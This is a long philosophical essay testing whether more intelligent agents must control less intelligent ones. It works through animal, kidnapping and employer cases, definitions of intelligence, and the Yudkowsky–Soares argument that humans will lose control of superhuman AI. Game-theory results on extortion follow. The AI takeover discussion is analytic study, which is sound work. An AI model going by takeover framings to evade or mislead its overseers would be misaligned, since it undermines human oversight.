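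This definition mostly concerns control over outcomes rather than over other agents, and an agent can have either kind of control without the other. A general whose troops obey every order can still lose the battle. A town with two bakeries can get its bread every morning without controlling either baker, even if one of them doesn't work that day. Chin and colleagues observe that discussions of AI usually concern whether people can constrain the AI system, not whether they can keep control over the outcomes they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They think people might keep control over those outcomes without directly controlling AI.

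People could also lose control over outcomes without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges may become less able to reach correct verdicts, but that doesn't mean the AI systems control them. Such a case is therefore not evidence for the takeover version of the control claim, according to which the more intelligent agent ends up in control.

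Control over outcomes probably matters more to most people, but the control claim is about agents. The two are closely related because B's behaviour can itself be the outcome A wants. If A can choose among several things for B to do, and B reliably does whichever A chooses, A controls B within that range of behaviour.

### A baby and its mother

Suppose a mother has a 10% chance of going to her baby in a given ten minutes if it is quiet, and a 95% chance if it cries. The baby's *M* is the difference, 0.85, so on Dahl's measure it has a lot of power over her. This is presumably what Hinton had in mind when he said the baby was in control. But a smoke alarm can have a larger effect on the people in a building, and nobody thinks it controls them. They leave because they don't want to burn, and the noise is evidence of a fire. A mother who wants her baby to be well may respond to crying in much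 the same way.

We can test whether a mother is following her baby's goals or her own by looking at cases where they conflict. A baby that cries during a vaccination wants the nurse to stop, but its mother holds it still. An older baby that screams for the kitchen scissors doesn't get them. Much of a baby's success is therefore luck in Barry's sense, since it wants milk and its mother wants it to have milk. But babies do overcome some opposition. Parents sometimes carry a baby around for hours, knowing that nothing is wrong with it, because it screams whenever they put it down.

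Pettit's account leads to almost the opposite conclusion from Dahl's. The mother can interfere with nearly everything the baby does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit accepts the awkward consequence that in a state of nature, without laws or other outside checks, caring parents dominate their children just as uncaring ones do. Laws against neglect and abuse make this domination less severe. Pettit also holds that dominators must be aware of their power, so a newborn dominates nobody.

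Chin and colleagues allow us to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, so a baby might count as controlling a few outcomes, such as whether it is fed. But it achieves these outcomes only through a caregiver, and could do very little if the caregiver stopped coming.

The most reasonable view is that the baby controls its mother over a narrow range, including when she gets up at night, as long as she sees no harm in doing what it wants. She controls much more of its behaviour. The baby is an exception to the control claim only if control over such a narrow range is enough, and in that case there are many other exceptions, such as a cat that gets its owner out of bed to feed it.

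### A fungus and an ant

Some parasites change their hosts' behaviour in ways that help the parasite. One of the best-studied is *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*, a fungus that infects carpenter ants in tropical forests. An infected ant leaves its usual paths, bites into the underside of a leaf close to the ground, and dies there with its jaws locked. The fungus then grows a stalk out of the ant's body and releases spores that can infect other ants. Biologists working in Thailand found most of the dead ants about 25 cm above the soil, where the temperature and humidity suited the fungus. When they moved dead ants to other places, the fungus reproduced less successfully.

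Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, but his formula is easy to apply to the fungus and the ant. Healthy ants rarely lock their jaws on a leaf and die there, while infected ants commonly do, so *M* is large. The fungus also benefits, and its success isn't luck, because the ant would not have behaved this way without the fungus.

Whether the fungus controls the ant depends on whether the fungus has goals. It has no brain and can't form a plan. It dominates nothing on Pettit's account, because domination is a relation between agents that act on their beliefs and desires. It probably isn't in control under Chin and colleagues' definition either, because it can't choose a goal or replace one with another. They make the same point about a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees because someone set it to. The fungus likewise didn't choose its function, which came from natural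 selection.

The fungus's behaviour looks purposeful, and one could argue that it is an agent because we can usefully describe it as trying to spread its spores. But to show that the ant follows the fungus's goals, we would have to know what the ant would do if those goals were different, and an individual fungus only ever has one goal. The closest we can get is to compare species of fungus. In some cooler forests, where trees shed their leaves, ants infected with related species bite onto twigs instead of leaves, and the twigs last through the winter. This suggests that natural selection has fitted the ants' behaviour to what each species of fungus needs, but it is evidence of control only if we count evolved functions as goals.

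If evolved functions count as goals, every infected ant is a counterexample to the claim that less intelligent agents never control more intelligent ones, since by most definitions an ant is more intelligent than a fungus. Other parasites that manipulate their hosts would add many more counterexamples. Anyone testing the weaker claim that such control is rare by counting pairs should therefore decide beforehand whether to include parasites. It seems better to leave out those that can't adjust their aims, because people who worry about control usually have in mind agents whose aims can change.

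Something without goals can still have a large influence, as a storm does when it keeps a fishing fleet in harbour. An agent can also control people through something without goals. In some warehouses, software assigns the work and cuts the hours of employees who are too slow. If the company changed its targets, the software would change its instructions and the employees would work differently, so the company controls them through the software. Some philosophers think markets and social structures can dominate people even when no agent is using them to control anyone. Pettit disagrees. In a passage Jaarte quotes, he says a dominating party "cannot just be a system or network or whatever".

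### A kidnapper and a hostage

Suppose a dim-witted kidnapper holds a brilliant mathematician at gunpoint and demands the number for her bank card. The chance that she tells him rises from almost zero to perhaps 95%. She badly wants to keep it secret, so he overcomes opposition, and if he had demanded her car keys instead, she would have handed those over. He therefore controls her under the goal-based definition. The case is also a good candidate for a counterexample to the universal form of the control claim, if his gun counts as a resource rather than as part of his intelligence.

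Philosophers disagree about whether a mugger dominates his victim. His power fits Pettit's definition while no one is there to stop him. Dorothea Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019), thinks that a definition based on the capacity to interfere is too broad. Someone who happens to have a gun has only an opportunistic capacity to interfere. Domination, in her view, also depends on social norms and laws that give people unequal status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. He has power over the slaveholder for a few minutes, but in that society he is still the one who is dominated. Her distinction is useful in a theory of justice but less relevant to the control claim, since an agent can have control for ten minutes without any support from the law.

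The kidnapper's control has limits. He can keep the mathematician in a room, but he probably can't tell whether a proof she writes for him is correct, so his control may not extend to her mathematics. His control may also end as soon as he falls asleep. And even while he controls her, by Chin and colleagues' definition he isn't in control of getting a ransom if her family can't pay or the police are likely to find him.

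### An employer and an expert

Dahl describes a company president whose senior staff comply at once whenever he announces a new policy, but the head of sales had suggested every one of these policies to him beforehand. Dahl uses the example to show that researchers need to know who acted first.

Knowing the order isn't enough, however. Suppose the head of sales put forward 20 policies in a year and the president adopted all of them. She may have talked him into them, she may have suggested only what she knew he would like, or they may have agreed from the start. To tell which, a researcher would have to find matters on which they disagreed. If he adopted her policy in nine out of ten such cases, she has a lot of control over company policy. If he rejected nine out of ten, he is in control, and she is good at predicting what he will accept.

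An employer and an expert can also control each other in different matters. Suppose the owner of a building firm employs a structural engineer. He decides which projects she works on, and she decides what he believes about the strength of a beam. On Pettit's account, he dominates her if he can fire her at will and she would struggle to find another job. A job offer from another firm would reduce that power. She dominates him too if she could mislead him with no risk of being found out, because misrepresenting someone's options is also a form of interference. Regular inspections by a second engineer would reduce her power over him.

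The owner of a building may fully control what an engineer does without controlling whether the building is safe. If the engineer follows every instruction but the owner can't tell good work from bad, the owner won't notice a mistake in her calculations. An employer therefore needs a way to check an expert's results even if the expert is perfectly obedient.

In the following table, the less intelligent agent is the baby, the fungus, the kidnapper and, by assumption, the employer.

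| Test for the less intelligent agent | Baby and mother | Fungus and ant | Kidnapper and hostage | Employer and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it change what the other does? (Dahl) | Yes | Yes, if the formula applies beyond people | Yes | Yes |
| Does it overcome opposition? (Barry) | Sometimes | Yes, if a fungus can want something | Yes | Depends on who prevails when they disagree |
| Does it have unchecked power to interfere? (Pettit) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if free to fire at will |
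| Does it reliably achieve its own goals? (Chin and colleagues) | A few | No, because it can't set any | Not if the ransom is uncertain | Only if it can judge the results |
| Does the other's behaviour follow its goals? | Over a narrow range | Only if evolved functions count as goals | Over a limited range, while captivity lasts | Over the choice of tasks |

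## When the claim is true by definition and when it can be tested

A dim-witted kidnapper who controls a brilliant mathematician looks like a counterexample to the control claim. A defender of the claim could reply that the kidnapper must be more intelligent than he seems, since he got what he wanted and she didn't. The same reply works for every counterexample, so nothing could refute the claim. But we would then learn nothing about kidnappers or machines from the claim, because "more intelligent" would mean little more than "in control".

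### How two definitions produce the conclusion

Few people argue like this openly. It is easier to arrive at the same position by accident, through steps that seem harmless on their own:

1. The more intelligent of two agents is the one that is better at achieving its goals.
2. When two agents want incompatible things, the one that is better at achieving its goals gets its way.
3. An agent that gets its way against another controls it.
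4. So the more intelligent agent controls the less intelligent one.

The first and third steps are definitions. The second is a claim about the world only if "better at achieving its goals" means better on the whole. In that case it can be false, since a woman who succeeds at almost everything she tries may still lose every dispute with her landlord. If the phrase means better at achieving them against this particular opponent, the second step is also true by definition.

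The third step also needs more argument. If two couples want the same house and one outbids the other, the winners get their way but don't control the losers. Someone who accepts the first two steps still has to show that the loser's behaviour follows the winner's goals.

Legg and Hutter's definition avoids most of this circularity because it measures success across a wide range of environments. Alexander says such measures aim to rank agents higher if they earn larger rewards "in some aggregate sense", so a higher-ranking agent can still do worse in any particular environment. Suppose Nora succeeds at 90% of ordinary tasks and Tom at 50%, but Tom wins nine out of ten contests between them. If those contests count for 1% of the total score, Nora scores about 0.89 and Tom about 0.50, so Nora is more intelligent by this definition even though Tom usually beats her.

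If the contest counts for a fraction *w* of the total, Nora scores 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.1*w* and Tom scores 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*. The two scores are equal when *w* is 1/3. Above that, Tom counts as more intelligent and the counterexample disappears. If *w* is 1, whoever wins the contest is more intelligent by definition. So the more the contest counts in the intelligence test, the closer the control claim comes to being a tautology, a statement that is true just because of what its words mean.

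Contests with other opponents also weaken the test, though less. If they make up most of the test, the control claim is mainly that people who win power struggles elsewhere will also win this one. That could be false, but it could also be true even if reasoning ability had no effect on who wins.

### Predicting and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work: predicting what will happen and steering the world towards particular outcomes.

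They think prediction has an objective score. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of rain. If we pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever actually happened, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. Claiming to be certain of rain earns 0.8 on average, so she has a reason to exaggerate. Scoring her by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive, because a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong scores minus infinity. Logarithms also give the same total whether we treat rain and wind as one question or two.

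We can't score how well an agent steers until we know what it is trying to achieve. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If both end up with pineapple, Bob has steered well and Alice badly.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, objects that this definition assumes the conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is a world-shaping agent by definition. The review points out that economists can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it.

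The objection is only partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of skilled steering is Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any person, but its opponent can turn it off, as with LeCun's gadget. Being good at steering in one domain therefore doesn't imply control over people. The argument becomes circular if "superintelligent" means better than people at steering everything, including people who resist, because it then follows from the definition that a superintelligence would prevail over us. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone will build such a system, or whether a system that is much better than people at science would also be better at steering people.

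Yudkowsky and Soares link prediction to steering by arguing that good predictions often require planning. A physicist who wants to predict how particles behave has to design an experiment, and may find halfway through that she needs stronger magnets. Reason answers that a weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts but still couldn't control the weather. Both points are correct. Better prediction may require some steering, but not necessarily much steering of other agents.

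Prediction alone would be a better proxy for intelligence when testing the control claim. A researcher can score forecasts without knowing who is in charge, then check whether the better forecaster in each pair is in control. The claim could easily fail this test, since generals have weather forecasters working for them. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that "words are just words" and don't object to other definitions in other contexts.

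### Ranking agents by contests

Some definitions measure intelligence only by contests. In 2011 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a measure based on a guessing game, in which one player tries to predict the other's next move and the other tries to be unpredictable. The opponents are ranked in levels of increasing difficulty, and a player's intelligence is the highest level it can beat.

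Hibbard's measure assigns agents levels based on how they perform against a standard set of opponents, so it doesn't determine in advance which of two agents would beat the other. Ranking the two by making them play each other would. Even then, winning wouldn't amount to control. A goalkeeper who correctly guesses where a striker will shoot can stop the ball without controlling the striker.

A forum post, *more on predicting agents*, ranks two agents directly by which can predict the other. Suppose an agent chooses its actions with a formula such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1, a polynomial of degree 2 (the highest power of *x*). A predictor that can represent polynomials up to degree 5 can work out the formula from a few observations and predict everything the agent does. A predictor that can represent only straight lines, which have degree 1, will usually make mistakes. The post suggests that an agent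 can have a decisive strategic advantage over another if it can predict the other but the other can't predict it.

One reply to the post points out that nothing would then be more intelligent than a random number generator. Another mentions that a child might answer "green" when asked for 2 + 2, which makes the child harder to predict than an adult. Agents can also succeed without predicting anything, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to our drugs. And in rock paper scissors, the safest strategy is to choose at random, so two good players can't predict each other.

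Predicting an agent is also different from controlling it, just as astronomers can predict a comet's path without controlling it. That makes prediction a poor definition of intelligence, but it also means we could test whether prediction and control are linked. A researcher could ask a manager and her assistant to predict each other's decisions for a month, then find out separately who is in control. The assistant may well predict better, since he has more reason to study his manager's moods than she has to study his.

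*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) generalises Turing's game to any two types of agent. An agent of type B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another B or an A pretending to be a B. A ranks at least as high as B if B can identify its partner with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small allowance, such as 0.05. A is strictly more intelligent if it can pass for B but B can't pass for A. The reasoning is that if A can pass for B, it can do whatever B can do, as far as B can tell.

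The last qualification matters because a chess program that can't hold a conversation can only guess who its partner is. It will be right half the time, so everything, including a doorbell, ranks at least as high as the program. The definition also requires several copies of each agent, which rules out comparing one manager with one assistant. Two agents with different strengths might each detect the other's imitation. Neither would then rank at least as high as the other, which would contradict Mitropolsky's claim that any two agents are comparable.

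The ranking may not be transitive either. Mitropolsky proves that it is transitive for a special class of agents, in a version of the experiment that lets the judge consult a copy of itself. These agents sometimes test a partner by asking it to imitate a third agent, and earlier conversation doesn't affect how they carry out such a request. He was still preparing experiments on leading AI models when he published the definition.

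Mitropolsky's test doesn't make the control claim circular, because passing for someone is different from controlling them. An actor who can imitate a general perfectly doesn't command the general's troops, though he might gain command by using the imitation to deceive them.

Intelligence can be defined without contests or even actions. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, considers agents that only produce true statements, as if in an empty room. He ranks them by how far they can extend a system for naming ordinals, numbers that continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, … past infinity. He proves that if agent A knows a program that generates everything agent B knows, and knows that B is always right, A ranks strictly above B.

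It follows that nobody can have this kind of complete knowledge of an agent that ranks above them. But control doesn't require such knowledge, since a shepherd controls his dog without knowing any program that generates the dog's knowledge. To show that no agent can control one that is more intelligent in this sense, the theorem needs a further premise about control, and that premise has to come from observation.

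### Two meanings in one argument

Even without defining intelligence by contests, people can reach a circular conclusion if they change the word's meaning partway through an argument. Magnus Vinding's *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals. Someone might argue that machines will be more intelligent than people because they already do better on many reasoning tests, that more intelligent agents get their way, and that machines will therefore get their way. The first premise is about cognitive abilities, but the second is nearly true by definition only if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals.

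In response to the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions, Vinding points out that a clever person without arms or legs would not escape from a lion. They could only imagine the tools they needed. People also needed hands, voices and a culture that accumulated over generations, and lions with strong enough armour might have killed us in large numbers.

Vinding also thinks that putting John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, in charge would have been a poor way to achieve world domination, and that Putin's or Trump's brain would be a better one to study for that goal. His evidence is a remark in which von Neumann favoured bombing the enemy today rather than tomorrow. One remark is weak evidence of how a person would have governed, and von Neumann doesn't seem to have tried to take over the world. But the example does show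 that mathematical genius and political success are different things, and that we need to measure how often they go together.

Vinding accepts that cognitive differences matter. He compares IQ to a country's gross domestic product, a single number that predicts a lot but depends on many things. He also rejects any sharp division between intelligence and tools, because he regards cognitive abilities as tools too. That may be right philosophically, but a researcher can still compare people who have the same external tools.

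The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* objects to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence on the grounds that a gift of a billion dollars would help people achieve their goals without making them more intelligent. One reply is that in Legg and Hutter's formal version, the money belongs to the environment. There, an agent is in effect an algorithm that enters each environment in turn and brings only its way of choosing actions.

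This reply works for programs in a mathematical model but less well for people, because strength and charisma seem to belong to a person just as much as reasoning does. The post therefore suggests another way to distinguish intelligence from other advantages. Intelligence helps an agent both choose good plans and carry them out, while money and charisma mainly help with carrying out plans, including foolish ones.

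Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as an agent's power to achieve what it wants, divided by the resources it uses. Suppose a rich candidate spends $6 million and wins 60,000 votes, while a poor one spends $1 million and wins 40,000. The poor candidate gets four times as many votes per dollar but loses the election, so the definition allows a more intelligent agent to lose. But simple division can also give absurd results, since a third candidate who spends $10 and gets two votes would count as five times as intelligent as the poor one. Comparing what agents achieve with equal resources is safer.

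### The survival of the fittest

Biologists have had a similar problem with "the survival of the fittest". If fitness means actual success in surviving and reproducing, the phrase means the survival of those that survive. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey, two philosophers of biology, point out that fitness defined this way can't also explain that success.

In 1979 Susan Mills and John Beatty answered that fitness is a disposition, or propensity, to survive and reproduce. Sugar in a jar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, two identical moths in the same wood are equally fit even if a bird happens to eat one before it breeds. The fitter of two animals can also die first through bad luck, so "the fittest survive" is no longer true by definition in each case.

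*fitness as a function* objects to this reply because a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves, and at best points to an explanation. A chemist explains why sugar dissolves by describing how water molecules pull sugar molecules apart. A biologist explains why dark moths survive better in a sooty wood by showing that birds find them harder to see on dark bark. The biologist can measure the colour of a moth's wings before any bird arrives.

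Defining the disposition is difficult too. According to Sober (2001), Beatty and Finsen (formerly Mills) later criticised their own earlier approach, asking among other things why fitness should be defined by the expected number of offspring in a single generation rather than over a longer period. Anyone who defines intelligence as a disposition to achieve goals also has to justify the choice of period, since a plan that looks foolish after a year may succeed after ten.

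The comparison suggests three ways to estimate an agent's disposition to achieve goals. A researcher could look at whether the agent prevailed in the dispute he wants to explain, which would be circular. He could look at how often it prevailed in earlier disputes, but this would only test whether winners tend to keep winning. Or he could look at something other than a dispute, such as how well the agent solves unfamiliar puzzles, which corresponds to looking at the moth's wings. Only this last method tests whether intelligence affects control.

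### Naming a capacity and then arguing for a correlation

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) shows how to make an argument about intelligence without using the word. He examines the idea that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still more intelligent one, which could do the same in turn, until machines were far beyond us. Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between people and machines, so Chalmers replaces it with two capacities. The first, *G*, is a capacity, such as programming ability, that improves the ability to create systems with more of it. The second, *H*, is whatever capacity we care about, such as the capacity to do science or to take over the world.

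To reach a conclusion about *H*, someone has to show that *H* rises with *G*. Chalmers distinguishes two ways this could happen. *G* strictly tracks *H* if, for example, an agent with twice as much *G* as another always has at least twice as much *H*. *G* loosely tracks *H* if, for any level of *H*, some level of *G* guarantees a higher level of *H*. He considers it an open question how strongly different capacities are correlated, and he warns that a correlation among people might not hold among machines. For example, a machine that can program might not be able to wage war or make peace.

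In the control claim, *G* could be skill at unfamiliar reasoning problems and *H* the capacity to get one's way with people who object. The claim then depends on a correlation that people can measure without agreeing on what intelligence is. The threshold version requires something like loose tracking, because its defenders believe that a large enough advantage in *G* guarantees control, or at least prevents the other side from gaining it.

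Strict tracking also depends on the scale. If one agent scores 100 on *G* and another scores 200, the second must have at least twice as much *H*. If we replace the scores with their base-10 logarithms, 2 and 2.3, the second agent needs only about 15% more *H*. Chalmers accepts that an argument about growing intelligence can succeed on one scale and fail on another, and he asks for a scale that fits our intuitive judgments reasonably well.

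He is also careful about exceptions to his conclusion, which holds only in the absence of "defeaters" such as disasters, active prevention and a lack of motivation. He points out that if a defeater could be anything that stops the predicted outcome, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. The gap version of the control claim risks the same problem because it holds other things equal. If "other things" includes whatever allowed the less intelligent agent to stay in control, no case can count against the claim. Its defenders should list the relevant factors, such as money and legal authority, before looking at any cases.

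### Having different people judge each property

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to find out whether intelligence and coherence go together when different people judge each one. An agent is coherent to the extent that a single consistent set of goals explains its behaviour. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal relentlessly. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this, partly because people are intelligent but often undermine their own plans.

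Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, one of whom had also drawn up a list, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he gave each a list in random order. He asked those judging intelligence to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence.

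Among living creatures, human organisations and machine learning models alike, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The judges of intelligence largely agreed, even about entities of different kinds, but the judges of coherence often disagreed widely, perhaps because they understood the question in different ways.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and lists many of its weaknesses. There were few judges, and they had similar backgrounds and gave only subjective opinions. At least one ranked every organisation above every individual because organisations consist of people. The judges may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of the crow's actions.

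A less coherent agent can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effective ability is roughly total ability multiplied by the fraction that the agent uses coherently. An agent with an ability of 40 that uses 50% of it coherently has an effective ability of 20, while one with an ability of 100 that uses 30% has an effective ability of 30. The results are therefore weak evidence against the takeover version, even if coherence does fall as intelligence rises.

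The method is more useful than the results for testing the control claim. One group could judge which agent in each pair is more intelligent, and another could judge which is in control. But a judge who knows that a woman runs a large company may rate her as more intelligent for that reason, even if nobody asks him about control. The judges of intelligence should therefore see only evidence that doesn't reveal who is in charge, such as anonymous answers to reasoning problems.

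Sohl-Dickstein also proposes replacing opinions with measurements. For intelligence, he suggests IQ for people, brain size relative to body size for animals, and training compute for AI models. For coherence, he suggests estimating how much of its time or money an organisation spends on things unrelated to its mission. These proxies would remove some of the subjectivity, but the three measures of intelligence have no common unit, so they couldn't rank a person against an animal or an AI model.

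### Six conditions for a test

To test the control claim, a study has to meet six conditions. Managers and their assistants can serve as an example.

1. **The researcher measures intelligence without looking at who controls whom.** The markers shouldn't know which answers came from managers, and the tasks shouldn't include disputes between the two people. If the researcher regards persuasion as part of intelligence, she can test it on strangers and on subjects unrelated to the office.

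2. **Both agents are on one scale.** Managers and assistants should take the same broad set of tests, and the gap version requires an interval scale.

3. **The boundary, time and resources are fixed.** The researcher settles these for the manager beforehand and gives her assistant the same conditions. For the gap version, the pairs should also be alike in money, authority and anything else on the list of relevant factors.

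4. **The researcher measures control separately.** Having the title of manager isn't enough, and neither is a large effect on Dahl's measure. The researcher has to check whether the assistant's behaviour follows the manager's goals when the two disagree.

5. **The claim has a stated domain.** It should specify the kinds of agents, the behaviours and the period. If it covered everything an assistant does, including at weekends, hardly any manager would control one.

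6. **Some possible result would count against the claim.** For the rarity version, the researcher might announce that the claim fails if the less intelligent person is in control in more than 10% of 500 randomly chosen pairs. She must also say how she will allow for errors in the tests. If she then finds such control in 40% of pairs, even after allowing for those errors, a defender can't rescue the claim by deciding that the managers must have been more intelligent after all.

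## What theorems say about unequal players

People who believe that control becomes impossible beyond some gap in intelligence, but can't say how large that gap is, need a proof. Mathematicians and economists have proved several results about unequal players that look useful here. Each theorem replaces intelligence with an exactly defined proxy, such as how many past moves a player remembers. These proxies meet one of the conditions for a test, because researchers can measure them without knowing who is in control. But a proxy may not track intelligence, and a theorem may concern something other than control, such as winning a game.

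### Variety of responses

In 1956 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which uses the number of responses available to an agent as a proxy for intelligence. Suppose a beginner rider wants her horse to go straight ahead. The horse may go straight or veer right by 10, 20 or 30 degrees. The rider can only leave the reins alone or turn the horse 20 degrees left. The table shows the resulting direction for each combination.

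| The horse veers right by | Rider leaves the reins alone | Rider turns it 20° left |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Straight | 20° left |
| 10° | 10° right | 10° left |
| 20° | 20° right | Straight |
| 30° | 30° right | 10° right |

Even if she always sees which way the horse is veering and picks the better response, she can at best limit it to two directions, such as straight ahead and 10 degrees to the right. If she also learned to turn it by 10 and 30 degrees, she could keep it straight every time.

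Ashby's law gives the general limit. Suppose there are *d* possible disturbances and *r* responses, and that any one response leads to a different result for each disturbance, as in both columns of the table. Then the agent can't reduce the number of different results below *d*/*r*, because each result can occur for at most *r* disturbances, at most one for each response. For the horse, this minimum is 4/2 = 2.

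Ashby's law limits an agent with few responses only if the same response has different results against different disturbances. Where that condition holds, the law seems to favour the control claim, because a more intelligent agent can usually think of more things to do, and an agent with few responses can't counter them all. Often the condition doesn't hold. A dim guard doesn't need a separate answer to each of a brilliant prisoner's plans if the same locked door defeats nearly all of them. The prisoner has to find a plan that the door doesn't stop, and the law doesn't determine how likely she is to find one.

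The number of responses available to an agent is also a poor measure of its intelligence. A toddler at a piano can play the same 88 notes as a concert pianist, but doesn't know which to play when. And an agent can borrow responses from others, as the guard does when he calls for help.

### Memory

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players meet repeatedly, they can base each choice on earlier rounds.

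Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that when a game repeats indefinitely with the same moves and payoffs, remembering more rounds than an opponent doesn't let a player reach a higher average score than a shorter memory would allow. Suppose Rosa remembers only the last round and Karl remembers the last thousand. For any strategy Karl uses, another that relies only on the last round leads to the same average scores. His extra memory might still help him find a good strategy, because the equivalent short-memory strategy depends on how Rosa plays, and he would need to observe or simulate many rounds to work it out.

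Press and Dyson also showed that Rosa can fix Karl's average score while responding only to the last round. The following strategy holds it at 2 points. The last column is Rosa's chance of cooperating next minus her last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0.

| What happened in the last round | Karl's points | Rosa's chance of cooperating next | Change from her last move |
|---|---|---|---|
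| Both cooperated | 3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Karl exploited Rosa | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Rosa exploited Karl | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In every row, the change equals (2 − Karl's points)/3. Over a long game, the changes must average zero because Rosa's moves only go back and forth between 0 and 1. Karl must therefore average 2 points per round, regardless of how he chooses his moves or how much he remembers.

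We can check the result with two simple strategies for Karl. If he always cooperates, Rosa cooperates two-thirds of the time, so he averages 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2. If he always defects, she never cooperates twice in a row, and she cooperates a third of the time after defecting. If *c* is the fraction of rounds in which she cooperates, then *c* = (1 − *c*)/3, which gives *c* = 1/4. Karl then averages 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2.

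Rosa's own average is about 3.67 in the first case but 0.75 in the second. Press and Dyson proved that she can set Karl's score to any value from 1 to 3 but can't set her own. She controls Karl's score but not his moves. If anything, she has less influence over his moves than an ordinary opponent would, because he scores the same whatever he does and so has no reason to prefer one move to another.

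She can come closer to controlling his behaviour by extorting him. With a different set of four probabilities, she can make sure that her average exceeds 1 point by three times as much as his does. She cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after Karl exploits her, 7/26 after she exploits him, and 0 after mutual defection. Karl maximises both their averages by always cooperating, which gives her about 3.73 points and him about 1.91. If he always defects, they both average 1.

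If Karl keeps adjusting his strategy to earn more, he will probably end up cooperating in every round. In simulations against a harsher version of his opponent's strategy, players who improved their scores in small steps always reached full cooperation, although Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens. It makes no difference how clever Karl's method of improving his score is. A program that stores four numbers can therefore get a much more sophisticated learning program to do what the simpler program's designer wants. This looks like a counterexample to the universal form of the control claim.

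Rosa's power comes partly from being unwilling or unable to change her strategy. Karl could refuse to cooperate, which hurts them both, in the hope that she will offer better terms. This might work if she is watching, but it can't work if she has left a program running unattended. Being unable to reconsider is an advantage here, though people would normally take it as a sign of low intelligence. The theorem shows only that a longer memory doesn't protect a player from this strategy. It doesn't favour the player with the shorter memory, because Karl could use the same strategy against Rosa.

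Memory can matter more when there are many players. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated evolving populations with 164 strategies. Players with long memories and sophisticated behaviour did better than many strategies that do well against a single opponent. Some evolved strategies could recognise copies of themselves through a sort of handshake. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

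Extortion also tends to disappear from evolving populations. When two extortioners meet, they soon defect all the time and get 1 point each, so more cooperative players can spread. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones unless they can recognise one another. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that related but more forgiving strategies did very well in all but the smallest populations.

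### People against extortionate programs

People don't always try to earn as much as possible. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each against one of four programs. Two were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but weren't designed to earn more than their opponents. The students played for money and didn't know whether their opponent was a person or a program.

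Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against. But they averaged only about 19 and 21 cents per round, while the generous programs averaged nearly 24. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones, although their financial incentives to cooperate were similar. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

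People who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the more extortionate program earned about 1.1 cents less per round, while the program earned about 2.9 cents less. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues accept that some people might not have had time to learn that cooperation paid, but point out that this wouldn't explain why people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex.

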